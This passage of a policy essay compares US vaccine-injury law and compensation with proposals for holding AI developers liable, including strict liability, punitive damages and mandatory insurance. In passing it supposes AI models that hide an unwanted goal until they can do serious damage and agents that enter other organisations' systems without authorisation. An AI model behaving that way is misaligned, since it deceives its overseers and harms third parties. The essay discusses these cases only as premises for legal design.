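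Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied in dissent that a side effect is unavoidable only if no feasible design would prevent it without making the vaccine less effective or too expensive. She argued that the ruling left "a regulatory vacuum", because the FDA reviews the vaccines that companies submit but cannot make a company replace an adequate vaccine with a better one. Most childhood vaccines had only one or two manufacturers, so competition would do little to fill the gap.

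Scalia's reading gives manufacturers certainty, which was much of the Act's purpose. But it also lets a manufacturer keep its protection after a safer design becomes available, as one did for whooping cough.

### The safer vaccine that came later

Japan had begun using an acellular vaccine, made from a few purified parts of the bacterium, in 1981. It had suspended the whole-cell vaccine in 1975 after two infants died following vaccination, and many parents still did not vaccinate their children after the suspension ended. In 1979 the country had about 13,000 cases of whooping cough and 41 deaths.

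The FDA licensed Lederle's own acellular vaccine in December 1991, but only as a booster for older children. Hannah was too young for it when she was vaccinated four months later. After trials in Italy and Sweden, the FDA approved acellular vaccines for infants in 1996, and Wyeth stopped making its whole-cell vaccine in 1998. HRSA's figures show no DTP distributed in the United States since at least 2006. The whole-cell vaccine's side effects were therefore unavoidable in the United States in 1986 only in the sense that no licensed manufacturer had yet avoided them.

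The new whooping cough vaccine causes fewer fevers and seizures, but its protection fades sooner. A 2012 study of Californian children found that their odds of catching the disease rose by about 42% with each year after their last childhood dose. Scalia had asked how much effectiveness a manufacturer would have to give up for a safer design, and judges would have struggled to answer that question for this vaccine. A training method that removes an unwanted goal may likewise make a model less useful.

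It isn't clear how much the law contributed to the change. Manufacturers switched while the Act gave them considerable protection, which counts against Sotomayor's fear that they would stop improving their vaccines. But until 2011 they could not be sure that the Act barred design claims, and much of the work came from Japanese scientists and government-funded trials. A law that protected AI developers because nobody could repair their models would be safer if the protection expired every few years unless an independent body found that repair was still impossible.

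### Changes since 2025

In 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the Secretary of HHS, promised to overhaul the compensation programme. He has argued for covering more conditions, including autism, although a special proceeding in the programme found no scientific support for the claim that vaccines cause autism. KFF reports that critics think adding common conditions without good evidence could bankrupt the fund. An advisory commission must review changes to the Table, and in January 2026 Kennedy removed four of its members, according to *Lawyers Threaten to Sue HHS Unless RFK Jr. Amends Vaccine Injury Table*, a report from an anti-vaccine group's news outlet.

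In October 2026 HHS announced a plan that includes a clinic for vaccine injuries at the National Institutes of Health and payments to doctors who report suspected side effects (Alvarado, 2026, *HHS launches new plan to strengthen vaccine injury research, reporting*). HHS is also drafting an injury table for COVID-19 vaccines. A House bill would move covered COVID-19 claims into the older programme, but Utter, who says she has a vaccine injury, fears in *The Illusion of Help* that a narrow table would still exclude most claimants. None of these steps restores the right to sue over a vaccine's design. Even an opponent of the manufacturers' immunity concedes, in *Kennedy Can End Big Pharma's COVID Immunity With a Signature*, that Kennedy's actions have not ended it.

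### Taking more care and doing less

Economists of law have long asked whether a firm should pay for harm it could not prevent. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, gave an influential answer in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), which distinguishes how much care a firm takes from how much of the activity it carries on. A driver, for example, can reduce accidents by driving more slowly (more care) or by making fewer trips (less activity). Under negligence, a court considers whether the driver was going too fast, but hardly ever whether the trip was worth making.

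Suppose a firm earns a profit of 10 per user on a product, and for each user there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the product will cause a stranger a loss of 200,000. The expected loss is 20 per user, and no precaution would reduce it.

| Per user | Negligence | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|
| Profit before claims | 10 | 10 |
| Compensation the firm expects to pay | 0 | 20 |
| Firm's result if it sells | Gains 10 | Loses 10 |
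| What the firm does | Keeps selling | Stops |

Under negligence, the firm owes nothing because it took every reasonable precaution. With a million users, it makes a profit of 10 million, while about 100 strangers lose a total of 20 million. Under strict liability, the firm would have to cover those losses, so it would stop selling the product unless customers would pay at least 10 more each. If they would, the product's benefits probably outweigh its harm, and the injured strangers are compensated.

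A developer that cannot repair its model can use that inability as a defence under negligence, but strict liability makes it consider whether to sell the model at all. Strict liability also rewards the search for a repair. In the example, a firm under strict liability earns nothing until it finds a repair and 10 million afterwards. Under negligence it earns 10 million either way, and finding a repair would only oblige it to pay for using one. A court could call the failure to do research negligent, but it would have to decide how much research was enough.

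The vaccine tax can influence how many doses are sold, but it gives manufacturers almost no incentive to take more care. A manufacturer pays the same 75 cents whether its vaccine injures one child in a million or ten. Congress first set the tax at $4.56 a dose for DTP and 6 cents for the version without the pertussis part, but replaced these rates with the flat one in 1997. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bruesewitz* case, Sotomayor noted that there was no evidence that the tax affected demand.

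### When the loss is larger than the firm

Strict liability depends on the firm being able to pay. Shavell examined this weakness in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Lawyers call a defendant "judgment proof" when it has too little money to pay a court's award.

Suppose an AI developer expects a $100 million profit from releasing a model that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $200 billion disaster. The expected loss is $200 million, twice the profit, so the developer should withhold the model. But the developer can lose no more than its assets, which are worth $50 billion. Its own expected loss is therefore only $50 million, and it releases the model for an expected gain of $50 million. Its calculation would be the same if the disaster cost $400 billion.

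Victims bear the unpaid $150 billion, or taxpayers do if the government covers it. A smaller developer has even less reason to avoid the same risk, since a company with $1 billion in assets would expect to pay only $1 million for it.

### Weil's proposals for AI

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, makes three main proposals to address both weaknesses.

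- **Strict liability.** Courts already apply it to "abnormally dangerous" activities such as blasting with explosives. Weil would treat the training and deployment of some advanced AI systems in the same way.
- **Punitive damages.** Courts normally award these extra sums, beyond compensation, against defendants who acted maliciously or recklessly. Weil would also award them after a modest accident that could have been a disaster, to charge the developer for the part of the larger risk that it could never pay.
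- **Required insurance.** A developer would have to buy cover in proportion to the harm its system might do.

The danger that remains after every precaution is a reason to make a blasting firm pay, but comment k treats it as a reason to excuse a vaccine maker. The two cases differ mainly in who bears the risk and who benefits. A quarry's neighbours get little from the blasting, whereas a vaccine protects both the vaccinated child and the people that child would have infected. A model that harms its own willing users is closer to the vaccine case, while an agent that attacks strangers is closer to blasting.

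In the example above, suppose the same fault also has a 1 in 10 chance of causing a small accident first, perhaps a break-in that costs another company $10 million. If the court adds $1.5 billion in punitive damages, the developer expects to pay an extra $150 million, which is a thousandth of the unpaid $150 billion. Its total expected bill rises to about $200 million, so it withholds the model.

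Insurance has much the same effect before any accident happens. The developer would have to pay at least $150 million before release to cover the missing $150 billion. An insurer also has its own reasons to inspect the developer's safeguards and charge less for better ones.

### Objections to making developers pay

A court would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened. If the true chance in the example were 1 in 100,000, the right award would be $15 million instead of $1.5 billion. Each side would find experts to defend its figure. The US Constitution also limits punitive damages, and the Supreme Court has suggested that they should rarely reach ten times the compensation. An award of $1.5 billion for a $10 million break-in would be 150 times the compensation.

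The method also works only if the small accident happens first and is likely enough. If the chance of that accident were 1 in 500, the court would have to award $75 billion, more than the developer owns. If a model hid an unwanted goal until it could do serious damage, a court would have no earlier case in which to award damages.

Insurance avoids that problem but may not be available. Swiss Re, which insures other insurers, estimated that natural disasters cost the insurance industry $137 billion in 2024, less than the single policy in the example. Insurers price storm cover from long records, which they lack for AI disasters. Requiring cover that nobody sells would amount to a ban. A ban may be right for some models, but a legislature that wants one should probably say so openly. The American nuclear industry has a compromise in which each operator buys about $500 million of private cover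 and all of them contribute if any reactor has a serious accident, which makes roughly $16 billion available. But the law caps their liability at that amount, and the pool would cover only about a twelfth of the $200 billion.

The experience with DTP suggests another objection to liability, that it can drive a product off the market even when its benefits far exceed its harm. A manufacturer's profit on a vaccine is a tiny share of the public benefit, so having to pay for all the injuries could make it stop selling, as two American manufacturers did. AI developers could fairly argue that the same is true of some models, such as one that speeds up the discovery of medicines. The government could pay the firm for the public benefit instead of excusing it from liability for the harm. The danger of a shortage is also smaller for AI than for vaccines, because several companies sell capable models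 and customers can usually switch if one withdraws.

A no-fault fund might suit some of the smaller harms. An agent's unauthorised entry into another organisation's systems usually leaves records, so a table could set a fixed payment for the cost of investigating and cleaning up, and victims would not have to prove negligence. Each developer should pay according to its own record of incidents, because a flat tax would not reward developers for making safer models. Delusions or suicides after long chatbot conversations would be much harder to list in the table because, as with the DTP injuries, it is hard to tell which cases the product caused.

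Such a fund should not come with immunity from lawsuits, at least for now. Vaccine manufacturers got immunity under a system in which the FDA tests and licenses every vaccine and can revoke the licence. No American agency does this for AI models. Lawsuits also force companies to hand over internal documents, which claimants to the vaccine fund cannot demand in the same way. Sharkey considers producing this information one of the strongest reasons to apply product liability to AI, and she would combine liability with safety reviews before sale.

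Money cannot compensate people who are dead, and a disaster that destroyed courts and insurers would leave no way to collect it. Weil's proposals are supposed to deter developers beforehand, through the losses they expect. But a chief executive who believes, perhaps wrongly, that there is no chance of disaster will not be deterred by liability that depends on that chance.

Shavell did not think liability was enough in such cases. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), he argued that liability works best when firms know more about their risks than a regulator does, and that regulation has the advantage when firms could not pay for the harm or might escape being sued. AI developers know more than regulators about how they train and test their models, but that is a weaker reason to leave safety decisions to them when a model may have a goal they have not detected.
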